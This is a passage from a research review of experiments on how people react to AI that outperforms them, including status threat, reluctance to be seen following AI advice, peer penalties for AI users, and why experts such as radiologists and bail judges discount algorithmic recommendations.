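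Neither scenario described the AI as better than the participant at making presentations, so both experiments concern receiving help more than being outperformed. Harari and Amir cite a study by Diebel and colleagues in which unprompted AI support reduced people's self-esteem about their competence, particularly when the AI seemed very knowledgeable. Competence alone may have the opposite effect. In *The New Social Image* (2026), about 50 participants read scenarios in which a team leader worked with an AI. They rated the leader's belief in her own abilities slightly higher when the AI was more competent, and lower when it took more initiative. Tesser's idea of reflected glory could explain the first result, because a leader can take some credit for a good assistant's work, but an AI that acts unprompted is harder to see as an assistant.

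The best-known evidence that machines threaten people's self-image less than other people do comes from research on jobs. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked participants to imagine a firm replacing workers with either new employees or robots. According to Workplace Insight (2019), 67% preferred human replacements when other people were losing their jobs, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own. Being replaced by a robot worried people more about their economic future but threatened their self-image less. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) reports that the threat to self-image was consistently the stronger of the two feelings.

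This fits Tesser's model, in which a less similar rival does less damage. A firm that replaces a worker with another person seems to be judging that worker, while a firm that buys a robot may only be cutting costs. Being replaced by a robot is still threatening, however, and participants imagined losing a job to the robot, not being worse at it. The result also need not conflict with Harari and Amir's finding about requested help, because Taylor was a friendly colleague, while the replacement worker was a competitor who had won the job.

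Fear of judgement can even draw people towards AI. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 participants imagined needing advice about a problem such as credit card debt, caused by either unavoidable medical bills or frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the problem was embarrassing. In another, 744 participants leaned more towards the AI when the problem was embarrassing and when the AI was described as highly skilled. In the third, people described real embarrassing problems of their own, and offered justifications for their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

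People evidently worry less about what an AI thinks of them, which should weaken any status threat from the adviser itself. They could still feel ego threat, which doesn't require anyone else's judgment, or be threatened by the opinions of colleagues who can see that the AI did better. The skilled AI in the second experiment was also better than another adviser, not the participant, which gives people a reason to choose the AI without lowering their own standing.

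### Belittling, withdrawing and caring less

The clearest sign of a defensive reaction to a superior AI comes from Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*. They asked 797 participants to imagine they had just finished a poker tournament. Each participant read about one counterpart, either a human or an AI, that had played about as well as they had or better, and then rated how willing they would be to work with that counterpart on an unrelated task.

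Using an unrelated task largely separates threat from information about the adviser's accuracy. Success at poker is weak evidence of ability at other work, and any evidence it does provide should favour the better player. Yet participants were less willing to work with the superior AI than with the equal one. Asbach attributes the drop to lower trust in the AI's benevolence, integrity and, surprisingly, competence. The lower trust in its competence is what we would expect if participants were belittling a rival that had beaten them.

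The drop in trust could have other causes. Poker rewards bluffing, so people may regard an outstanding player as a skilled deceiver and trust its integrity less. They may also assume that an AI that excels at poker is good at little else, and so trust its competence less. Asbach tested whether trust explained people's reluctance, but did not test envy or injured self-esteem. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article by one of the study's authors for a Berlin research institute, interprets the results through Tesser's model and describes withdrawal from a superior rival as a typical defence. That reading is plausible, but the case for it would be much stronger if the study had measured threat.

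Comparing the AI with the human counterparts could help decide between these explanations. If a superior human lost as much trust as a superior AI, the effect would probably come from losing, or from poker, rather than from anything specific to machines. In the summary, Asbach reports that the superior AI lost trust, but not whether a superior human lost as much. Asbach also reports that people preferred the AI to the human at both levels of performance, so the loss of trust in the superior AI was not enough to make them prefer a human who had also beaten them.

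Other experiments have found less defensiveness. Participants who lost in Yokoi and Nakayachi's experiments mostly credited the opponent's ability, even though blaming bad luck could have protected their pride. Japanese participants tend to explain their failures modestly, which might account for this result in two of the experiments, but the American participants gave the same explanation. In the second experiment, fewer participants wanted to play the same opponent again after losing to the AI than after losing to a "human", but the first and third experiments did not find this difference.

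Evidence that people care less about a skill after being outperformed comes mainly from comparisons with other people. In *Social comparison threat and coping*, Meyer, Zenses and Morina (2026) gave 129 students at a German university a memory task that supposedly predicted academic success. During the task, a coloured bar showed invented feedback. One group saw its standing fall until only 20% of earlier participants ranked lower, and the other saw its standing rise. The first group then said that doing well mattered less to them and that they cared less about improving. However, when Meyer and colleagues offered everyone another short round, the groups did not differ statistically significantly in how many people accepted.

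People may make a similar adjustment on behalf of humanity as a whole. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes an "AI effect" in which people rethink what makes humans unique as machines take over abilities that only humans used to have. A reviewer might do this on a smaller scale. If she decides that her work is really about judgement and context, not accuracy on routine cases, she can concede that the AI is more accurate and still feel entitled to overrule it. She may be right about what counts, so the shift in priorities doesn't prove that she is being defensive.

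Some people respond to a superior AI by trying harder. In two experiments published in 2021, researchers led participants to believe that an AI had done better or worse than they had, first on a test of ignoring distracting information and then on an intelligence test. Participants who thought the AI had beaten them did better afterwards, but only if they felt neither self-threat nor discomfort towards the AI. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* summarises the result as people rolling up their sleeves. Losing and feeling threatened are therefore separate, and a study that records only who lost can miss who felt threatened.

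*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived, and moves that nobody had played before became more common and more successful. Professionals care deeply about their skill at Go, yet as a group they did not turn away from the machines that beat them. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), machines can change how people solve problems if the strategies they discover are non-trivial, learnable and clearly better. A Go player who learns a machine's move gains some of the machine's skill and can win with it, but an overseer who approves an AI's correct answer often learns nothing she can use again and may get no credit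 for it.

### From wounded pride to discounted advice

The last step in the chain has the least evidence, because researchers have mostly measured attitudes, imagined choices or other kinds of behaviour.

| Study | What participants went through | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tost and colleagues | Received advice from human experts and novices | Actual use of advice |
| Asbach and colleagues | Imagined losing to or matching an AI or human | Trust and stated willingness to collaborate |
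| Harari and Amir | Imagined receiving help | Self-threat and stated willingness to accept help |
| OwnYourAI | Won or lost a rigged puzzle contest | Beliefs about themselves and anxiety about AI |
| Yokoi and Nakayachi | Lost a rigged game | Explanations for losing and choice of a rematch |
| 2021 experiments | Heard that an AI had done better or worse | Performance on a later test |
| Granulo and colleagues | Imagined losing a job | Preferences and feelings |
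| Reich and Teeny | Saw work labelled as AI or human | Self-confidence and, in one study, agreeing to write a story |
| So, Sussman and Yang | Imagined problems or described real ones | Choice of adviser and what people disclosed |

Only Tost and colleagues measured how people used advice, and their advisers were human. The forecasters studied by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey were closer to an overseer's situation, because they bet real money after seeing a statistical model outperform them. But they were also reluctant to use the model in choices where their own pride was not at stake.

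Researchers could test the final step by combining existing methods. Participants would lose or draw a rigged game against an AI, then make estimates in an unrelated task with advice from the same AI. Everyone would see the same record of the AI's accuracy in the second task. If the losers gave the advice less weight and scored higher on self-threat than those who drew, the evidence for the chain would be much stronger. Researchers could also include a third group that lost to a human before taking the AI's advice, to check whether losing in general had put people in a bad mood.

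### How losing could produce deference

The same defeat could also make people rely on an AI too much. A person who loses may conclude that she is not very good at the task, expect to lose again and leave the decision to the AI. Psychologists have found that people who blame a failure on something lasting, such as ability, have lower expectations of future success. The losers in Yokoi and Nakayachi's study gave that kind of explanation, and the losers in the puzzle experiment were less confident in their ability at the task.

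The two reactions would move the radiologist's choice of weight in opposite directions. In the earlier example with independent errors, her errors were typically 10 months and the software's were 5, so the best weight on the software was 0.8. Suppose she always chooses the weight that would be best if her beliefs about those errors were true. After losing to the software in a contest, she might doubt herself, belittle the software or do both.

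| Reaction | Error she believes she makes | Error she believes the software makes | Weight she gives the software | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| Doubts herself | 15 | 5 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| Belittles the software | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Both | 15 | 10 | 0.69 | 4.6 |

In this example, self-doubt reduces her accuracy by almost nothing, because it only makes her defer slightly more to software that really is better. Belittling the software reduces her accuracy by more than a month. If she does both, the reactions largely cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at her weight of advice might conclude that losing had barely affected her.

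Deference is more dangerous when an overseer's main job is to catch occasional serious errors. If the software sometimes reads the wrong hand or mixes up two patients, the radiologist has to notice that something is wrong and trust herself enough to object. Lower self-confidence would shift her response bias towards acceptance. It could also harm her discrimination if she stops checking carefully because she expects to find nothing the software has missed. This last effect is an inference, with some indirect support from Reich and Teeny's story experiment, in which more confident people were more willing to attempt the task.

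Direct evidence that self-doubt increases reliance on AI is limited and mixed. In another of Asbach's experiments, 595 participants forecast demand for ten products before and after seeing an AI's advice. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a personality trait associated with worry and self-doubt, relied more on the advice. The experiment measured actual use of advice, but participants had not lost to the AI, and a personality trait is different from a temporary loss of confidence. Harari and Amir's results suggest the opposite. Their participants were less willing to accept help when it made them question their competence, even though accepting it in a scenario had no real downside.

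One possible explanation is that people defend themselves while they still think they can compete and defer once they have given up. Meyer and colleagues draw on a theory that people see a performance gap as a challenge if they think they can close it and as a threat if they don't, and that people who feel threatened may put in less effort. Someone who has just started losing to an AI might dispute its answers, while someone who has lost for years might approve them without much thought. If so, an average across a group of reviewers could show no effect of being outperformed, even though some were rejecting good work and others approving bad work.

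## Fear of losing standing with colleagues and observers

An AI that outperforms a reviewer can also threaten her standing with other people. If her colleagues get the same AI, she may lose her lead over them. If they can see how often she takes its advice, they may think less of her. Researchers can study both worries by varying whether other people get the AI or see how often she relies on it, while keeping the AI itself the same.

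### Losing a lead over colleagues

SimanTov-Nachlieli (2024), in *More to Lose*, examined the first worry in five experiments. In the first, 209 business students guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, much as Logg and colleagues' participants had. After a 15-second wait, supposedly for scoring, they were told that their performance was either "high" or "average" relative to other participants. This feedback was assigned at random, so the two groups were equally good at the task on average. The students then read that a highly capable image-processing AI might be introduced in a second round, where everyone could use it, and rated their support for introducing it from 1 to 7.

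The second and third experiments used the same task with American employees. In the fourth, employees recalled a work task at which they were either among the best or about average, and imagined that their employer was considering an AI tool for it. In the fifth, they imagined working as programmers with a high or average rank.

| Experiment | Participants | Support, high rank | Support, average rank | Difference in standard deviations |
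|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students guessing weights | 209 | 4.92 | 5.39 | −0.31 |
| Employees guessing weights, own score also shown | 810 | 5.33 | 5.81 | −0.35 |
| Employees guessing weights, possible bonus for performance | 395 | 5.18 | 5.94 | −0.47 |
| Recalled job task | 619 | 5.15 | 5.39 | −0.17 |
| Imagined programming job, ranks expected to change | 892 (with the row below) | 5.48 | 5.82 | −0.30 |
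| Imagined programming job, ranks expected to stay the same | | 5.91 | 5.62 | +0.27 |

The effects are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4. High-ranking people mostly favoured the AI, but less so than others.

A high rank also tells someone that she is good at the task, which might make her think she doesn't need help. The second experiment therefore told people separately whether they had got 8 or 6 of their 10 guesses right and whether that was high or average compared with others. Everyone read that the AI was typically right 90.5% of the time. Someone who knows her own score and the AI's learns little from her rank about how much the AI would help her. Yet a high rank lowered people's recommendation of the AI by 0.61 points on a nine-point scale, whichever score they had received. Scoring 8 rather than 6 lowered it by 0.30. Participants believed that the AI would be introduced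 only if enough of them recommended it, and that a bonus might depend on the whole group's accuracy, so they had a financial reason to support it. SimanTov-Nachlieli found the same pattern among 400 British employees who used AI at work at least weekly.

The third experiment measured both explanations. Participants rated whether the AI would worsen or improve their standing relative to others, and how confident they were in their own estimates and in the AI's. A high rank raised expected loss of standing by 0.66 points and self-confidence relative to the AI by 1.02 points. Each point of expected loss was associated with 0.59 points less support for the AI, and each point of relative confidence with 0.27 points less. By these figures, standing accounted for about 0.39 points of the lost support (0.66 × 0.59) and confidence for about 0.28 (1.02 × 0.27). For recalled job tasks, standing accounted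 for 0.17 points and confidence for 0.23. The difference between standing and confidence was not statistically significant in either case, so the two explanations seem to matter about equally.

That split relies on people's ratings of their own expectations, and someone who dislikes the AI for another reason may also rate it as bad for her standing. "Loss of standing" is also a slightly misleading label, because high-ranked participants, on average, expected the AI to help their standing a little, though less than average-ranked participants expected it to help theirs. The high-ranked participants averaged about 3.6 on a scale where 4 means no change and higher scores mean a loss. However, of the 26 high-ranked students who voted against the AI in the first experiment, about seven gave reasons to do with losing their position. One wrote, "I don't want the bad ones to be good".

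Money made surprisingly little difference, so people evidently care about rank for more than the pay attached to it. The students had no financial incentive. In the third experiment, some employees expected a bonus based on their performance relative to others and some a bonus based only on their own. The gap in support between high and average ranks was 0.98 points under relative pay and 0.55 under absolute pay, but this difference was not statistically significant. The pay scheme did not change the pattern in the fifth experiment either.

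In the fifth experiment, SimanTov-Nachlieli manipulated the threat directly. Half of the participants read that employees at other companies had all benefited equally from the AI, so ranks were not expected to change. The other half read that some had benefited more than others, so ranks were expected to change. High-ranked participants supported the AI less than average-ranked ones when ranks were expected to change, but more when they were not. Part of this reversal came from average-ranked participants, whose support was 0.20 points lower when they had no prospect of moving up. The two descriptions also imply different things about how useful the AI is. A top programmer who reads that some people benefit less may reasonably suspect that she will be one of them, and SimanTov-Nachlieli cites studies in which language models helped weak performers more than strong ones.

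All five experiments measured support for introducing an AI that everyone could use, not how much weight people gave its advice. A person could vote against a tool and then follow its advice closely once she had it. For oversight, the results therefore bear more directly on who decides whether reviewers get AI assistance than on how reviewers use it. An organisation that consults its best reviewers may hear more opposition than the tool deserves, because those reviewers have the most rank to lose.

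### Being seen to take an AI's advice

The best evidence on how an audience affects advice taking itself comes from two experiments by the economist David Almog. In the first, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), he recruited 220 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". After each choice, they saw the answer of an AI they knew to be 85% accurate and could switch to it. They earned $5 if their final answer was correct on one randomly chosen image.

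All participants had to join a video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew from the start that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The caller was a stranger, the call lasted a minute or two, and his opinion had no effect on their pay.

In the second experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) made future work and pay depend partly on the impression workers made. He hired 450 freelancers with data work experience through Upwork, an online labour marketplace, for a similar image task. They got $10 and knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, partly on the advice of a human resources specialist. The specialist would see only final accuracy for a third of the workers, but for the rest would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All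 of them knew that the specialist's instructions were to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

| | Prolific, AI use private | Prolific, AI use reviewed | Upwork, AI use private | Upwork, AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
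| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

In both experiments, people used the AI less when someone would review their use of it, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. For every ten extra recommendations they turned down, they got about six fewer answers right. Even people whose AI use was private did worse than the 85% they would have scored by always following the AI, so fear of being seen added to an existing under-reliance.

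The freelancers did not make up for this by working harder or choosing better. Those under review spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which were no more accurate. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the data from workers with privacy, their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers under review. In signal detection terms, being reviewed shifted workers' response bias towards rejection but did not improve their discrimination.

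These experiments come close to the clean test of status threat, because the groups differed only in what someone else would see. Apart from fearing for their reputation, participants may have taken the announcement that their AI use would be reviewed as a hint to use it less, although Almog kept the wording neutral. But on Prolific, 42 of the 110 participants facing a review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who were not, which fits a social explanation. The drop on Prolific was concentrated among non-white participants, but this comparison was exploratory and included fewer than 90 of them, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference.

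Neither experiment varied how good the AI was, so while the results show that people dislike being seen to depend on an AI that outperforms them, they don't show that its superiority is the reason. People might be just as reluctant to be seen following a mediocre AI, or more so, since following a good one is easier to defend.

To find out what the freelancers feared, Almog let them choose one compliment for their public profile, saying that they worked hard, were skilled or had confidence in their own judgment. Confidence was the choice of 11.9% of workers whose AI use was private, compared with 25.8% of those who expected their profile to mention their AI use. The instructions had suggested that heavy AI use might worry future employers. This probably inflated the workers' concern, but it would not obviously have led them to choose confidence over skill or effort. Half of the workers under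 review knew that the specialist had been told of their strong track records, but they cut their use of the AI just as much as the other half. Several explained that the specialist would now expect more of them.

### Whether colleagues really think less of AI users

The freelancers were right to fear that using AI would hurt their standing, at least with one another. Almog later asked 93 of those who had worked under review to score the profiles of 20 other workers, each showing final accuracy and AI use. Scorers were more likely to be matched with workers they had scored highly, and they earned more if their match did well in the next round. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three more of the AI's answers therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one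 answer wrong. Some penalty may be defensible, because accuracy over 50 images is a noisy measure and a worker who needed less help may be more skilled. But workers would have the same AI in the next round, so knowing when to follow it was part of the job.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) also reports that this fear matched reality, in four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way. An earlier poster by the same team, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that AI users were also rated lower than employees who got help from other sources, so the penalty is not just for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

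*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers assessed the same piece of Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Doctors may have more to lose. In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at a large American health system to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 2025). The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for making one. The same clinicians thought generative AI was somewhat useful for making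 accurate assessments. A reviewer who starts from an AI's answer and decides whether to approve it is more like the physician with the lowest rating than the one who used AI as a check. However, the clinicians were volunteers judging a stranger from a short description, and they would probably give AI use less weight when judging a colleague whose work they knew.

How much people mind AI use also depends on the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised using AI for technical jobs such as writing code far less than for social ones, where it suggested that the user did not care. This fits the fairly small penalty for engineers. The penalty may also shrink over time. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that using AI reveals less about a person once everyone does it, and that colleagues also react to the quality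 of the work she produces with it. If so, the 2024 ratings of physicians may already overstate the penalty, but the rivalry that SimanTov-Nachlieli studied would remain.

### When a client also consults an AI

People can also feel that an AI lowers their standing when someone else consults it. In *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*, Setionago (2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. The first used people with experience of advising, and the others asked members of the public to imagine being advisers in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition. All participants read that a client had received their advice and then consulted either another human adviser or an AI.

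Participants were less motivated to keep working with a client who had turned to an AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm. The reaction persisted when the client had used the AI only for background information or to supplement the human adviser. Spassova and Palmeira argue that advisers take the comparison as an insult because they think AI is much less capable than a trained professional.

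This is a threat to status, but it comes from being treated as the equal of a supposed inferior. It could fade as advisers come to respect AI, or be replaced by the fear of being outperformed. The participants rated their motivation in an imagined relationship, so the experiments don't show that they would give worse advice. A human rater whose employer checks her judgments with an AI might react the same way and put less effort into them, but the experiments didn't test this.

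### When an employer can see what an overseer accepts

Software that records an overseer's decisions gives her employer roughly what the human resources specialist saw: how often she went along with the AI. Almog uses a simple model to show how this can change her decisions. Suppose that she and the AI disagree, that her own answer has a probability $p$ of being right and that the AI's has a probability $\kappa$. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever $p$ is below $\kappa$. If her employer also judges her by how often she switches, the best policy for her reputation is to switch only when

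$$p < \kappa - \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy that the employer would, in effect, trade for one less switch. The freelancers' scores for one another imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.49, so an overseer judged by these freelancers would do best to keep any answer with about an even chance of being right.

An employer who wants people to use AI would push her the other way. If $\lambda$ is −0.1, the threshold rises to 0.95, and she replaces answers she is 90% sure of with AI answers that are 85% likely to be right. Visibility then makes her rely on the AI too much, and accuracy falls again. Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Almog cites research by Alex Albright suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a mistake becomes public. An overseer who expects trouble only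 if she wrongly overrules the AI has good reason to approve its work.

It is unknown which of these pressures is stronger in real oversight. Almog's participants committed to an answer first, so each switch was a visible change of mind. An overseer who sees the AI's answer before forming her own has nothing to retract, and approving it may look like the normal outcome. She might start to worry only when her record shows that she approves nearly everything, because that could make her look careless or her job look unnecessary.

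Rejecting more of the AI's work could be worthwhile if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection, but that depends on which outputs she rejects. Suppose 2% of the outputs she would normally approve are wrong and, like the freelancers, she rejects more of them without getting better at telling which are wrong. Her extra rejections would then include about 49 good outputs for every bad one.

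## Why experts give algorithmic advice less weight

Organisations usually choose overseers for their expertise, hoping they will identify the bad outputs rather than just reject more. Experts may know things that an AI doesn't, which would justify giving its advice less weight. They also have more to lose if the AI is better at the work they built their reputations on. In SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments, people randomly told that they ranked highly were less keen on introducing a capable AI. But real experts differ from novices in knowledge, confidence, workload and legal responsibility as well as rank, so any of these could explain why they discount advice.

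### Whether experts discount more

Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw identical advice labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm, and could revise their answers.

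The online workers gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it a weight below 0.3 under either label, and overall they relied on advice 0.6 standard deviations less than the online workers did. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the professionals were less accurate than the online workers with advice from an algorithm.

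Three forecasts are a weak basis for estimating how much accuracy the professionals generally lose by discounting advice. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the United Kingdom, but 1.55 on the sanctions, which it rated 12% likely and which came two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The professionals were also older and almost all men, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups.

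Radiologists seem to judge advice from AI more harshly, but mainly in what they say about it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading such images. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis written by human experts but labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw six accurate diagnoses and two inaccurate ones.

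The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label. The other doctors rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors that Gaube and colleagues report, the 0.31-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that the radiologists were more averse to AI. The label did not reliably affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses.

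Expertise did help doctors spot errors. The radiologists rated inaccurate advice one point lower than accurate advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other doctors. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses right, compared with 17% of the others. But 28% of radiologists got both wrong, as did 42% of the others. These doctors saw the advice before making their own diagnoses, and many radiologists accepted too much of it.

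In at least one study, participants with more expertise were more accepting of recommendations. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, asked 57 master's students to assess reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The students disagreed more with recommendations labelled as coming from an AI, but those who knew more about security tended to agree more with the recommendations. The students were not professionals, and it may take only moderate knowledge to see that a recommendation is sound.

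In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022), corporate IT support workers solved problems with and without an algorithmic tool, and only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. The most experienced workers were best equipped to correct the tool's mistakes but also more inclined to reject its good advice. Comparing only novices with everyone else could hide this peak at moderate experience.

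### What would tell the explanations apart

If experts do discount advice more, the reason matters because a remedy for overconfidence may not reduce fear of blame. Each explanation implies at least one prediction that the others do not clearly share.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Private information | Experts' overrides improve accuracy, and experts override less once the AI has the same information |
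| Overconfidence | Experts discount human and AI advice alike, and discount less after learning how often they are wrong |
| Double counting | Experts move too far when the AI's advice rests on evidence they have already used |
| Burden | Experts accept less as advice accumulates, even when it is good, and accept more when there is less of it |
| Liability | Acceptance rises or falls depending on whether following the AI protects experts from blame |
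| Status or identity threat | With the AI's accuracy held constant, experts discount more when it excels at their own speciality or when colleagues can compare them with it |

Several explanations can be true at once. An overconfident expert may also find advice tiresome to assess, and a threat to her status could make her overrate her own judgment.

### What experts know that an algorithm does not

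Radiologists often have useful information that an AI was never given. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from patients' chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned only from images. The researchers scored each answer against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

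Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, so they were right to think that an X-ray alone leaves out useful information. Seeing the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers with the best estimate that combined the AI's prediction with her own unaided reading of the same case. They found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, even after accounting for what the radiologists knew themselves.

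Private information can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct among those she releases, whether or not she is good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released because the court assigned cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden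 it at random. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that the additional facts they considered were useful. The worse judges did less well than the predictions, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

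The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for similar kinds of defendants, but they were better at choosing which recommendations to override. Resentment of the algorithm could have raised override rates in both groups, but it would not explain why one group's overrides were so much better. The two groups had similar years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Selecting overseers by seniority, or by how often they disagreed with an AI, would not have identified the best judges.

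These results show that an organisation can check whether an expert knows something the algorithm does not, and only a minority of these judges did. The study had no novices, so it does not show that experts use algorithms worse than novices would.

### Overconfidence and double counting

The national security professionals discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, as we would expect if they were too sure of their own forecasts. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that research by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found such officials consistently overconfident. The underlying article, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), explains why they may find it hard to notice their overconfidence. If a general estimates a 70% chance of victory and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky, and it takes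 many forecasts to tell which.

But Friedman found similar overconfidence in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. Overconfidence can therefore explain why security officials discount advice, but not so easily why they discount it more than the public does. Experts might be unusually overconfident about questions in their own field, which could explain the difference, but the main comparison by Logg and colleagues combined all four tasks, including a weight guess and a car sales forecast.

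Experts can also give an AI too little weight and still let it move them too far. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,L_{\text{AI}} + d\,L_{\text{own}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of disease that she reports, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the strength of her own evidence and $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the AI's, both in log odds. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, she underweights the AI relative to herself. Even with $b = d = 1$, she gets the right answer only if $L_{\text{AI}}$ leaves out anything that she has already counted.

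Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction, taken on its own, would multiply the odds by 4, but it rests entirely on the same shadow, so it adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. If she treats it as new evidence but gives it only half weight ($b = 0.5$), she multiplies her odds by 2 and reports 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too confident even though she discounted the AI.

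Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best described their radiologists was one in which they both underweight the AI and double count evidence. In that model, a radiologist who only underweights the AI still benefits from seeing its predictions, and she can end up worse off only if she also double counts. Wounded pride might lower $b$, but it wouldn't lead her to double count, so pride alone cannot explain why such an accurate AI failed to help. The radiologists had also seen the AI's performance figures and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. If they felt threatened by the AI, few responded by openly disparaging its accuracy.

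### The effort of weighing advice

Experts may also stop taking advice because assessing it takes effort. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 online participants, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Each decision offered two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's advice and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

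One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input would be highly valuable, and twice saw the message "No advice available" between the third and sixth decisions. The researchers had chosen those two decisions at random. All the advice in both groups recommended a good option, so accuracy could not explain any difference in acceptance.

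The researchers classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. In the last two decisions, the AI always advised participants in both groups to choose a different option from the one they had picked.

| Last two decisions | Self-perceived experts, always advised | Self-perceived experts, advice sometimes withheld | Others, always advised | Others, advice sometimes withheld |
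|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | 38% | 53% | 73% | 68% |
| First choice was good | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Final choice was good | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Reported burden of using the AI (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

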